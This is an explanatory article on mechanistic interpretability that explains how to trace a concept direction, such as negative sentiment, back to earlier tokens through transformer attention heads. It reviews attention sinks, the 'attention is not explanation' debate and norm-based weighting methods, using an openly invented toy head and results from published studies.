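# Tracing a concept direction back to earlier tokens through attention

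## What is being traced, and the parts of a transformer involved

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn the text into lists of numbers (vectors) and pass these through a stack of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of such networks, have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. For instance, a passage's vectors tend to lie further along one direction the more negative its sentiment is.

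A model can represent a concept at a token that doesn't itself express it. For example, in the text "The film was dreadful, she said. Her mood:", a model predicting the next word will plausibly represent negative sentiment at the final colon. Since a colon suggests no mood on its own, that sentiment would have come from earlier in the text. Tracing the concept back means finding out which earlier tokens supplied it and which parts of the model carried it to the colon.

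### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Many models also put a special start token in front. Each token has a position, counted from the left. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the example has twelve positions, with the start token first, "dreadful" fifth, the comma after it sixth and the final colon twelfth.

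The model looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, in a learned table. Each position then keeps its own running vector, called the residual stream, and the later parts of the model work by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

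Each layer adds two things, first the output of its attention heads and then the output of its MLP. Writing $x_i^{\ell}$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_i^{\ell,h} + \text{MLP}_i^{\ell}.$$

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll this down to the first layer. The state at any position then equals the token's embedding plus everything that every head and MLP has added at that position so far, and most of the arithmetic of tracing uses this sum.

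### Attention heads

A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs independently. Each head has learned query, key, value and output matrices. A head performs two largely separate operations to compute what it adds at position $i$.

The query and key matrices settle where the head draws from. The head multiplies the state at $i$ by the query matrix, and the state at each candidate position $j$ by the key matrix. The dot product of the two results (multiply matching entries, add them up) gives a raw match between $i$ and $j$:

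$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},$$

where $k$ is the width of the head. The second formula, the softmax, turns the matches into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A mask sets the match with every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight is zero. A head can therefore draw only on earlier positions and on its own.

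The value and output matrices settle what the head moves. Multiplying the state at $j$ by both gives the transformed value $v_j = W_O W_V x_j$, the vector that the head would add at $i$ if it attended to $j$ and nothing else. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the head's actual output as the weighted sum

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

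A head is much narrower than the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions according to Elhage and colleagues, so it can pass on only part of what a source state holds. The state at "dreadful" may strongly represent negative sentiment, but a head that attends to it may pass on something else, such as the fact that the word is an adjective.

### MLPs, normalisation, and why only attention crosses positions

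The other half of a layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It uses one matrix to map the state into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and uses a second matrix to map the result back to the stream's width. It processes each position separately, using the same matrices for all of them. Barez and colleagues describe its usual roles as transforming features and retrieving factual knowledge.

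Modern models normalise the state before passing it to heads and MLPs, so the $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the head's formulas are, strictly, normalised states. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both cases the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the operation is not linear. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant and fold the rest of the operation into the matrices that follow.

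Attention is the only component in this inventory that mixes positions, which it does through the sum over $j$ inside each head. The embedding table takes one token at a time, and the MLP works on one position at a time. Normalisation computes its mean and deviation over the entries of a single position's vector, and the additions join only vectors that belong to the same position. Without the heads, the final colon would have the same state whether the film was dreadful or delightful. Elhage and colleagues find that a transformer with no layers can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

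Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, where they block attention between chosen positions, which they call attention knockout, and measure what the model loses. Attention has the same role in newer models such as Llama 3, which shares keys and values among groups of heads and has gated MLPs, and DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its keys and values and splits its MLPs into many "experts".

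An MLP at the target token can build a concept from information that attention heads brought there separately, so the concept itself need not have come from an earlier token. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) compares two prompts in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they took either 1000 mg or 8000 mg of Tylenol and feel great. At the digit that differs, the early layers represented no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, where the model had combined the dose with its context, a direction for "terrified" was much stronger for the higher dose, and the gap was pronounced at the colon just before the model's reply. Tracing "terrified" back from that colon need not lead to the digit 8, even though the digit is the only difference between the prompts.

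### The concept direction and its score

A concept direction $d$ is a vector of length 1 in the residual stream. The concept score of the state $x_i$ at position $i$ is the dot product $x_i \cdot d$. Since $d$ has length 1, the score equals the length of the state's projection onto $d$, with a minus sign if the projection points opposite to $d$. For negative sentiment, a high score at the final colon means the state there lies far along the direction associated with negative text.

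Researchers find such directions by comparing states. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave models short film reviews built from a template, some with positive adjectives and some with negative ones. Their simplest method subtracts the mean state at the negative adjectives from the mean state at the positive ones. They also tried clustering, principal component analysis, a linear classifier, and a method that trains the direction to flip the model's output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them.

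The recipes roughly agree on where sentiment lies, but less on how much the direction controls. In Pythia-1.4b, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of real review phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the state along each direction. Swapping along the direction trained for this purpose reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases, while swapping along the mean-difference direction reversed it in 17.4%. Someone who traces a direction that reads sentiment well may therefore be tracing only part of what the model uses.

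Sofroniew and colleagues extracted directions for 171 emotion words from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters who felt each emotion. They measured many scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", before the reply begins. Scores there correlated at 0.87 with scores over the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the punctuation mark ending the user's message. They found that when a later word such as "her" refers to someone whose emotion the text has described, the direction for that emotion is weak at that word in early layers and stronger in later ones. Both findings make a colon after "Her mood" a sensible place to look.

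Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that "this concept is a direction" has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset, which limits how far such a score can be trusted. Evidence from several models supports a direction for some concepts, including sentiment. But studies of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and a single dot product cannot identify a position on a circle. Barez and colleagues add that even a direction that works may not be the only way the model represents the concept. A concept's direction also changes from layer to layer, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, so $d$ should come from the layer where the score is computed.

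### The question, and two meanings of "supplied by"

Tracing measures how much of the concept score at target position $i$ came from source position $j$ through head $h$. The target is fixed at the start, and here it is the final colon. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so this twelve-token text gives 1,728 combinations of head and source for that one target. Summing over sources gives a score for each head, and summing over heads gives a score for each source token, but either sum loses the other breakdown.

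"Came from" is still ambiguous. Suppose someone claims that the comma supplied the negative sentiment at the colon through some head.

The claim can be about how much the comma contributed to the concept score. The state at the colon is a sum, and the dot product distributes over sums, so the score splits into one term for each head and source position, one for each MLP, and one for the embedding. The comma's term for that head, called its source contribution, is what the comma supplied through that head in this run of the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that grade answers, splits the grade in the same way but only by whole component, using the direction that produces the grade in place of $d$. Some terms are negative and lower the score, so they are not fractions of a whole.

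The claim can instead be about how far the score falls when we cut the connection between comma and colon in that head and run the model again. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical methods, defines causal attribution this way, as the change in the model's behaviour when one forces an internal object to take another value.

If someone deletes a single term from a head's sum, leaves the other weights alone, and reads the score right after that layer's heads have added their outputs, the score falls by exactly that term's share. The drop can differ from the share when more layers lie between the deletion and the reading. The next normalisation divides by a different number, later heads compute new queries and keys and may attend to different tokens, and other components may hold the same information and make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*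 (2024) illustrates this compensation with a head that contributes 0.5 to the score of the right answer. Removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, because later parts of the model restore roughly 0.3.

A component's direct contribution to the output can differ greatly from the effect of intervening on it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how DeepMind's large model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, focusing on the 45 heads and MLPs with the largest direct contributions to the answer. The effect of intervening on a component followed its direct contribution "only somewhat". The two largest contributors had much smaller effects than their direct contributions suggested. One head had an unusually large effect, mostly through other heads it influenced.

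A share describes what happened in a run, while a cut describes what would have happened in a different run, so neither is an approximation of the other. "The comma supplied it" can be true as a claim about shares and nearly false as a claim about cuts.

### A toy head

The worked examples apply the methods to the example text using an invented head, head A. The target is the final colon, and $d$ is the direction for negative sentiment, so a positive dot product means more negative sentiment. All the numbers are invented.

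| Source position | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Dot product of transformed value with $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "dreadful" | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Comma after "dreadful" | 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The three weights add up to 1, so the other nine positions get zero weight from head A. The head attends mostly to the start token, whose transformed value is almost negligibly short. The vector it would move from "dreadful" is long but points mostly away from $d$. The vector from the comma is shorter and points nearly along $d$.

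In the toy example, a comma holds more usable sentiment than the word "dreadful". Tigges and colleagues found something similar in real models. A model classifying film reviews lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy when they removed the sentiment direction from the states at all positions, and 36% when they removed it only at the commas, where earlier heads had gathered the sentiment of the preceding words. Each column of the toy table ranks a different source first: the start token by attention weight, "dreadful" by length, and the comma by dot product with $d$.

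## Why attention weights alone do not answer the question

Attention weights are the easiest part of a transformer to read, and researchers often plot them as a heatmap over the text to suggest which words a model relied on. A heatmap for head A would show the start token as brightest (0.70), followed by "dreadful" (0.20) and the comma (0.10), even though the start token supplies none of the negative sentiment at the colon. Its transformed value has a dot product of 0 with $d$, so its weighted contribution is 0.70 × 0 = 0.

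### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight carries no information about the vector it multiplies. A head computes its weights and its transformed values with separate matrices, so most of the weight can fall on a position whose transformed value is almost zero, as it does in head A.

A long transformed value may add little to the concept score. The one from "dreadful" has length 4.0 but lies at about 83 degrees to $d$, so only an eighth of its length counts towards the score. The one from the comma lies at about 34 degrees to $d$, so most of its length counts. A transformed value can also point against $d$, in which case a higher attention weight lowers the score.

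The heatmap also labels each position with its original word, but the head reads states that earlier heads and MLPs have already changed. Head A draws most of its sentiment from the comma, and an earlier head presumably moved it there from "dreadful", which makes the comma a relay token. Head A's weights show only the last step, from the comma onward.

### Attention sinks

The start token in the toy example is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but contributes little to the output. Sinks are often the first token of the text. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) plots the attention of a head in Llama-3-8B that attends both to the words answering a question and to the first token, which is unrelated to the answer.

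Attention sinks are unsurprising given the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1. If a head moves a kind of information that most texts lack, it has nothing useful to add at most positions, but it must still place its full weight somewhere. Placing it on a position whose transformed value is close to zero does little harm. The first position suits this well because every later position can attend to it. The first position can attend only to itself, so in a model that always begins with the same start token, its state is the same for every text. A head can learn to match that fixed state and write almost nothing from it. This argument from the architecture doesn't prove that training produces sinks for this reason.

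The heatmap is still misleading after we remove the sink. If we drop the start token and rescale the other weights to add up to 1, "dreadful" gets 0.67 and the comma gets 0.33, even though the comma contributes more of the sentiment.

An attention sink can affect the concept score even if it adds nothing to it directly. Head A adds 0.35 to the score, with 0.20 × 0.5 coming from "dreadful", 0.10 × 2.5 from the comma, and nothing from the start token. If we barred the head from attending to the start token, the softmax would spread the freed weight over the other two tokens in proportion to their current weights, and the head would add about 1.17, more than three times as much.

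### The "attention is not explanation" debate

In 2019, researchers argued over attention heatmaps, mostly those of recurrent networks. For *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a state for each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these states, and a final layer used the average to make the prediction.

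If attention weights show which words mattered, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with two such measures. The first was the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, which measures how much the prediction changes with a small change to each input word. The second was the change in the prediction when they deleted each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

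Attention weights agreed only weakly with the gradient and deletion measures. On IMDb film reviews, their average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The best BiLSTM result in the paper's table was only 0.47, for patients without diabetes in a set of hospital notes.

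Jain and Wallace also replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, so each word's state depended only on that word. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the sports posts. They suggest that the problem comes from computing attention over states that all the words have influenced and then displaying it over the original words. The comma example has the same labelling problem, so this is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone tracing a concept.

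Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights at least correctly rank the states entering the attention layer by their importance to the model's output. They trained classifiers to predict question topics and review ratings, set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the final classification layer again. Removing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, and in the vast majority of cases removing the top state didn't change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because the relevant evidence is spread across a document, but they still find it surprising for models that typically attend over ten or fewer sentences.

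They then removed states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by attention weight often beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight did much better. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking for over half of the test texts.

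This gradient has a simple counterpart in a transformer head. Head A adds $\sum_j \alpha_j (v_j \cdot d)$ to the concept score, so the gradient with respect to the weight $\alpha_j$ is $v_j \cdot d$, the last column of the toy table. Serrano and Smith also tried multiplying the gradient by the weight, which in head A gives exactly the source contribution, $\alpha_j (v_j \cdot d)$. Ranking by this product often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone.

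### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights to see whether the prediction changed. Randomly shuffling them often made little difference. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 for classification, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the model's highest weight was on "waste", but an alternative set of weights that emphasized "was" gave essentially the same prediction. They concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

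In the toy example, too, different attention weights can add the same amount to the concept score. Weights of 0.30 on the start token, 0.70 on "dreadful" and 0 on the comma add 0.35, as the actual weights do. The comma supplies most of the sentiment under the actual weights, while "dreadful" supplies all of it under the alternative ones. The two sets of weights produce different vectors with the same projection onto $d$.

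With enough tokens, different weights can give exactly the same vector. Suppose a head can attend to $n$ positions. Stack their transformed values as the rows of a matrix $T$, so that the head's output is $aT$, where $a$ is the row of weights. Adding a change $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves the output as it was whenever

$$\tilde a\, T = 0 .$$

These harmless changes form the left null space of $T$, whose dimension is $n - \operatorname{rank}(T)$. The rank can't exceed the head's width $k$, because every transformed value has passed through a space of only $k$ dimensions. So when $n$ is larger than $k$, infinitely many rows of numbers produce the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), by Brunner and colleagues, makes this argument and finds that most of the attention BERT gives to its separator token lies in the null space. For BERT-base, *Effective Attention Sheds Light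 On Interpretability* (2021) gives a head width of 64 and a maximum length of 512 tokens, which leaves a null space of at least 448 dimensions for an input of that length.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out a gap in the argument. Attention weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the null space alone doesn't guarantee an alternative that satisfies this. Requiring the changes to sum to zero adds one constraint, so a suitable $\tilde a$ exists whenever $n > k + 1$. A small enough step along $\tilde a$ also keeps every weight positive, since a softmax never gives exactly zero to a visible position (the zeros in the toy head are rounded). A head of width 64 therefore always has alternatives once it can attend to 66 positions. The twelve-token example is too short for this guarantee, and if its transformed values are linearly independent, only one set of weights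 gives the head's output.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts an alternative set of weights only if the head could have produced it from its own queries and keys. In tracing, the weights of a given run are known, so source contributions computed from them are well defined. But later layers receive only the sum of these contributions, so they cannot distinguish the real weights from the alternatives.

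### The reply, and how much carries over to transformers

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. They argued that the model learned its attention layer together with its other parameters, and that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that produce them. Jain and Wallace had also searched for weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any single model would produce all of them. And because the classifier reduces a whole review, 179 words on average in IMDb, to one number, many different weights can give the same output, so finding an alternative explanation doesn't show that the original one is false.

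Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers. The first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. If the model does just as well, the learned weights contribute too little to explain its predictions. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as the maximum) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes diagnosis task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, so they dropped AG News and the other news dataset from the debate.

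The second test retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies with the starting point alone. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, it varied surprisingly little. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the very different alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace found for that class less impressive.

For the third test they trained a simple network that sees each word on its own, and fixed how much each word counted using weights from elsewhere. Good weights should help even a model that can't see context. The fourth test trained a whole adversarial model to match the original's predictions while attending differently, so that one set of parameters had to work for every text. The F1 scores of the simple network under different weights were:

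| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter did find adversarial models. On IMDb, one matched the original's F1 score with substantially different attention, though the difference was smaller than in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search. Attention weights from the adversarial models were usually a poor guide for the simple network, except on the anemia dataset. The original weights therefore contained real information about which words matter, even though a model could reach the same predictions without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can offer a plausible explanation,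 but they advise caution for anyone who wants the one faithful explanation.

All three 2019 papers tested attention layers that feed almost directly into a classifier, and their firmest conclusions are about recurrent networks. The correlations they report shouldn't be taken as estimates for a language model, where every layer has attention and each head adds to a residual stream alongside many others. Setting the weights equal in one head of GPT-2 small would test only 1 of its 144 heads and leave the other 143 running.

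Two of the problems carry over because they follow from the arithmetic. A weight still multiplies a vector whose size and direction it doesn't determine, and a concept score is a single number, like the output of a two-way classifier. The labelling problem is probably worse in a transformer, since every layer of attention mixes the positions again.

### Learning which heads' weights to trust

More recent work has made good use of attention weights in transformers by distinguishing between heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from an example in which Phi-3.5-mini reads a report and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends strongly to the distances of his three field goals, while two others attend to apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over heads would mix the first head's useful signal with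 attention to these other parts.

Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of a source $s$, which may be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues mask random halves of the sources in all heads and layers and record how the probability of the generated sentence changes. They then fit the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources track these probabilities. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 maskings each, about 64,000 runs of the model.

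In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, AT2 consistently beat both gradients and a plain average of attention weights at predicting what happens when sources are removed. It performed about as well as a method that fits a new model of removal effects for each text, which takes at least 32 runs of the language model per text. Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a single run of Llama-3.1-8B, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked about as well as ones learned on the task itself.

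This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which sources matter, and it is a stronger test than agreement with gradients because it compares predictions with the effects of actually removing sources. But AT2 predicts the probability of generated text, not the score along a concept direction. It also gives each head one coefficient for all sources, so it can't correct for transformed values that differ between positions. With head A alone, any positive coefficient would still rank the start token first.

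The coefficients don't show which heads carried the information. A head can get a large coefficient because it attends to the same places as the heads that move the relevant information. If the coefficients were fitted to the concept score at the colon instead of the probability of a sentence, they would predict how cutting a source changes that score, but the shares would still be unknown. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that the weights capture only first-order effects and miss interactions between tokens.

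### Reading sources from one head

Basu and colleagues go further and identify sources from a single head. They study extractive question answering, where the answer appears word for word in a supplied text. They took 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct generate a text for each. They then replaced the true answer in each text with a similar one, for instance placing the Space Needle in New York, so that the model could only get the expected answer from the text. To find the heads responsible, they patched heads by replacing each head's output with its output from a run on a corrupted text and question. Patching about ten heads together brought the average probability of the answer below 0.05. In Llama-3-8B, removing the direct effect of the components they had found reduced accuracy on a separate set of questions from 0.84 to 0.12.

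Among these heads, they looked for one whose attention within the text was sharply concentrated, and found that this attention tended to fall on the answer. Their method, AttnAttrib, reports the passages where this head's attention peaks as the model writes its answer, comparing weights only within the supplied text. It beat several baselines, including gradients and asking the model to name its source.

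The scores fall when answering a question takes more than finding one passage. On the HotpotQA dataset, the F1 score for identifying supporting passages in Llama-3-8B was 0.59 for questions needing one step and 0.43 for those needing five. It was 0.14 for comparison questions answered with only yes or no, and rose to 0.48 when Basu and colleagues had the model include supporting words from the text. A concept score is probably closer to the yes-or-no case. When a model copies an answer, the attended position is closely tied to the output, but negative sentiment at a colon need not correspond to any word that a head copies.

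The same head can also attend strongly to a token that doesn't supply the answer. Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in the text with something unrelated, such as a dash, so that the model answered from what it had learned in training. The head still attended strongly to the replaced token, but this attention didn't determine the model's answer. When they multiplied the highest match within the text by 10 in the heads of three attention layers, the model answered from the text in 92% of these questions.

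So even the most successful use of raw weights depends on knowing more about the head than its weights. Basu and colleagues chose their head from a set that patching had already shown to move answers. Choosing a head for negative sentiment in the same way would first require finding out what it moves along $d$.

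## Weighing attention by the size of what is moved

The simplest way to correct an attention weight is to multiply it by the length of the transformed value, the vector that the weight scales. For head A, this gives weighted lengths of 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the start token, 0.20 × 4.0 = 0.80 for "dreadful" and 0.10 × 3.0 = 0.30 for the comma. The start token drops from first place to last, and "dreadful" moves to first. The comma ranks only second, although it supplies most of the negative sentiment.

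### Rewriting the head's output

A head doesn't actually compute transformed values. It multiplies each source state by the value matrix, which gives a raw value vector with $k$ entries. It averages these vectors using the attention weights, and then multiplies the average by the output matrix:

$$\text{head}_i = W_O \Big( \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j \Big).$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

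$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The two forms are equal for a given run. The second has one vector per source position, $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, whose length is $\alpha_{ij}\lVert v_j \rVert$ because attention weights are never negative. The source state also influences its own weight through the key matrix, so the product describes what the head moved in this run, not what it would move if the source state changed.

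Some models, including BERT, add a constant vector (a bias) to every raw value. Since a head's weights add up to 1, this bias adds the same vector to the output wherever the head attends. Including the bias in each transformed value changes the lengths but not the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) includes it and calls the method norm-based analysis, after the mathematical term for length.

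For a whole layer, the measure is the length of the sum of the vectors that its heads take from one source. If two heads move opposite vectors from a comma, the layer has moved little from it, and adding the two lengths would hide this.

### Raw and transformed lengths

Some researchers use the length of the raw value vector $W_V x_j$ instead, which is easier to obtain because the model already computes that vector. Within a head, the two lengths rank sources identically if the output matrix stretches every direction by the same factor, but otherwise the rankings can differ. Suppose the raw vectors at "dreadful" and the comma have lengths 2 and 6, and the output matrix doubles the first and halves the second. The attention-weighted raw lengths are then 0.40 and 0.60, which puts the comma first. This ranking is correct for negative sentiment only by coincidence, because raw length does not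 depend on $d$ either.

Raw lengths also depend on how scale is divided between a head's value and output matrices, which is arbitrary. Doubling the value matrix and halving the output matrix would double all the head's raw lengths without changing the vectors it writes, so comparing raw lengths between heads means little. In models such as Llama 3, several heads share one value matrix, so they have identical raw vectors at each position but different output matrices. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) handles this for Llama and Qwen by copying the shared value matrix once for each head and pairing each copy with that head's own part of the output matrix.

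Raw lengths can still support a claim that a head moved very little. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, uses raw lengths averaged over heads to argue that attending mostly to tokens with short vectors leaves a state nearly unchanged. The output matrix can stretch a vector only by a limited factor, so a very short raw vector stays short unless that factor is large, but a long one may shrink to almost nothing.

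### Vector lengths in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the lengths of the transformed values vary enough to matter. They measured these lengths in each of the 144 heads of BERT-base, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Each sequence was at most 128 tokens long and held two consecutive paragraphs, with a special token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph.

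The standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22% of their mean. In the most uneven head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The source states varied less, by 12% on average, so most of the spread came from the value and output matrices. In a sample of heads, these matrices together stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

A spread of 22% matters to a ranking by weight because large weights and short vectors tend to occur together on particular tokens. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separator tokens, −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for everything else. An appendix describes these figures as correlations with the weighted length, which would make the negative values more striking. Earlier work had found that BERT attends heavily to separators and punctuation. Their contributions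 were generally small by weighted length, which supports the view that BERT attends to a separator when a head has nothing to add.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that words that were rarer in BERT's training text tended to have longer transformed value vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common, and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 for attention weights. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so those tokens don't fully explain the difference. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words mostly by shortening the vectors it moves from them.

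Vectors at commas are short on average across many heads and texts, but the comma in a film review may be where sentiment has collected, as Tigges and colleagues found. Dropping punctuation from the analysis because it usually contributes little could remove the relay token.

### Word alignment in translation

The BERT results show that lengths and weights disagree, but not which is the better guide. To find out, Kobayashi and colleagues used translation, where people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. They trained a transformer to translate German into English, fed it the reference translations, and looked at the attention from English positions to German words. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest weight and, separately, the one with the highest weighted length, then compared both sets of choices with human alignments. The alignment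 error rate measures the disagreement and is 0 when there is none.

They tried this at two moments, when the model read an English word as input and when it was about to produce that word. The error rates, in percent and averaged over five training runs, were:

| How the German word was chosen | When reading the English word | When producing it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, average over layers | 68.5 | 68.4 |
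| Attention weight, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Weighted length, average over layers | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| Weighted length, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Weighted length, layer that moves the most | 25.0 | 83.0 |

For comparison, the dedicated alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Weighted length did better than attention weight in every matching comparison, mainly because the end-of-sentence token attracted high weights but had short vectors. In a second model with eight heads per layer instead of four, the gap for the best layer at reading was wider, with error rates of 26.3 for weighted length and 38.7 for attention weight.

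Length can be a misleading guide to where to look, because the heads that move the most do not always carry the information in question. In the last row of the table, choosing the layer with the highest average weighted length found the best layer for reading, but for producing it gave an error rate of 83.0, about twice that of the best layer.

Word alignment is also a task that suits vector length. A German word and its English translation usually have the same full meaning, so the total size of what the model moves is a reasonable measure. But negative sentiment is only one of many properties a head may take from "dreadful", so the total size may be a poor measure of how much sentiment the head moves.

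### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

A head's output joins a state that already exists at the target position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to include that state and the normalisation that follows. In BERT, the attention part of a layer computes

$$\tilde x_i = \text{LN}(y), \qquad y = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, v^h_j .$$

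With the divisor fixed at its value in the run, $s(y)$, each term $y_j$ of the sum can go through the normalisation separately:

$$g(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma ,$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Adding up the results, plus the learned shift, gives exactly the layer's normalised output. Llama and most other recent decoders normalise the state before the heads read it, so the stream itself receives the plain sum.

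Kobayashi and colleagues used this to ask how much of a token's new state comes from other tokens. They divided the length of everything that came from other positions by that length plus the length of what came from the token's own position. The average ratio depends heavily on what the measure includes:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
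| Weighted vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the existing state assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted vectors and the existing state | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Less than a fifth of a token's new state comes from other tokens when contributions are measured by vector length, though nearly all of it seems to when they are measured by attention weights alone. The vectors attention adds are much shorter than the ones already in the residual stream. This may explain why other researchers could replace many heads' attention patterns with uniform ones with little loss in performance, but the 2021 experiments only measured vectors and included no intervention to test that explanation.

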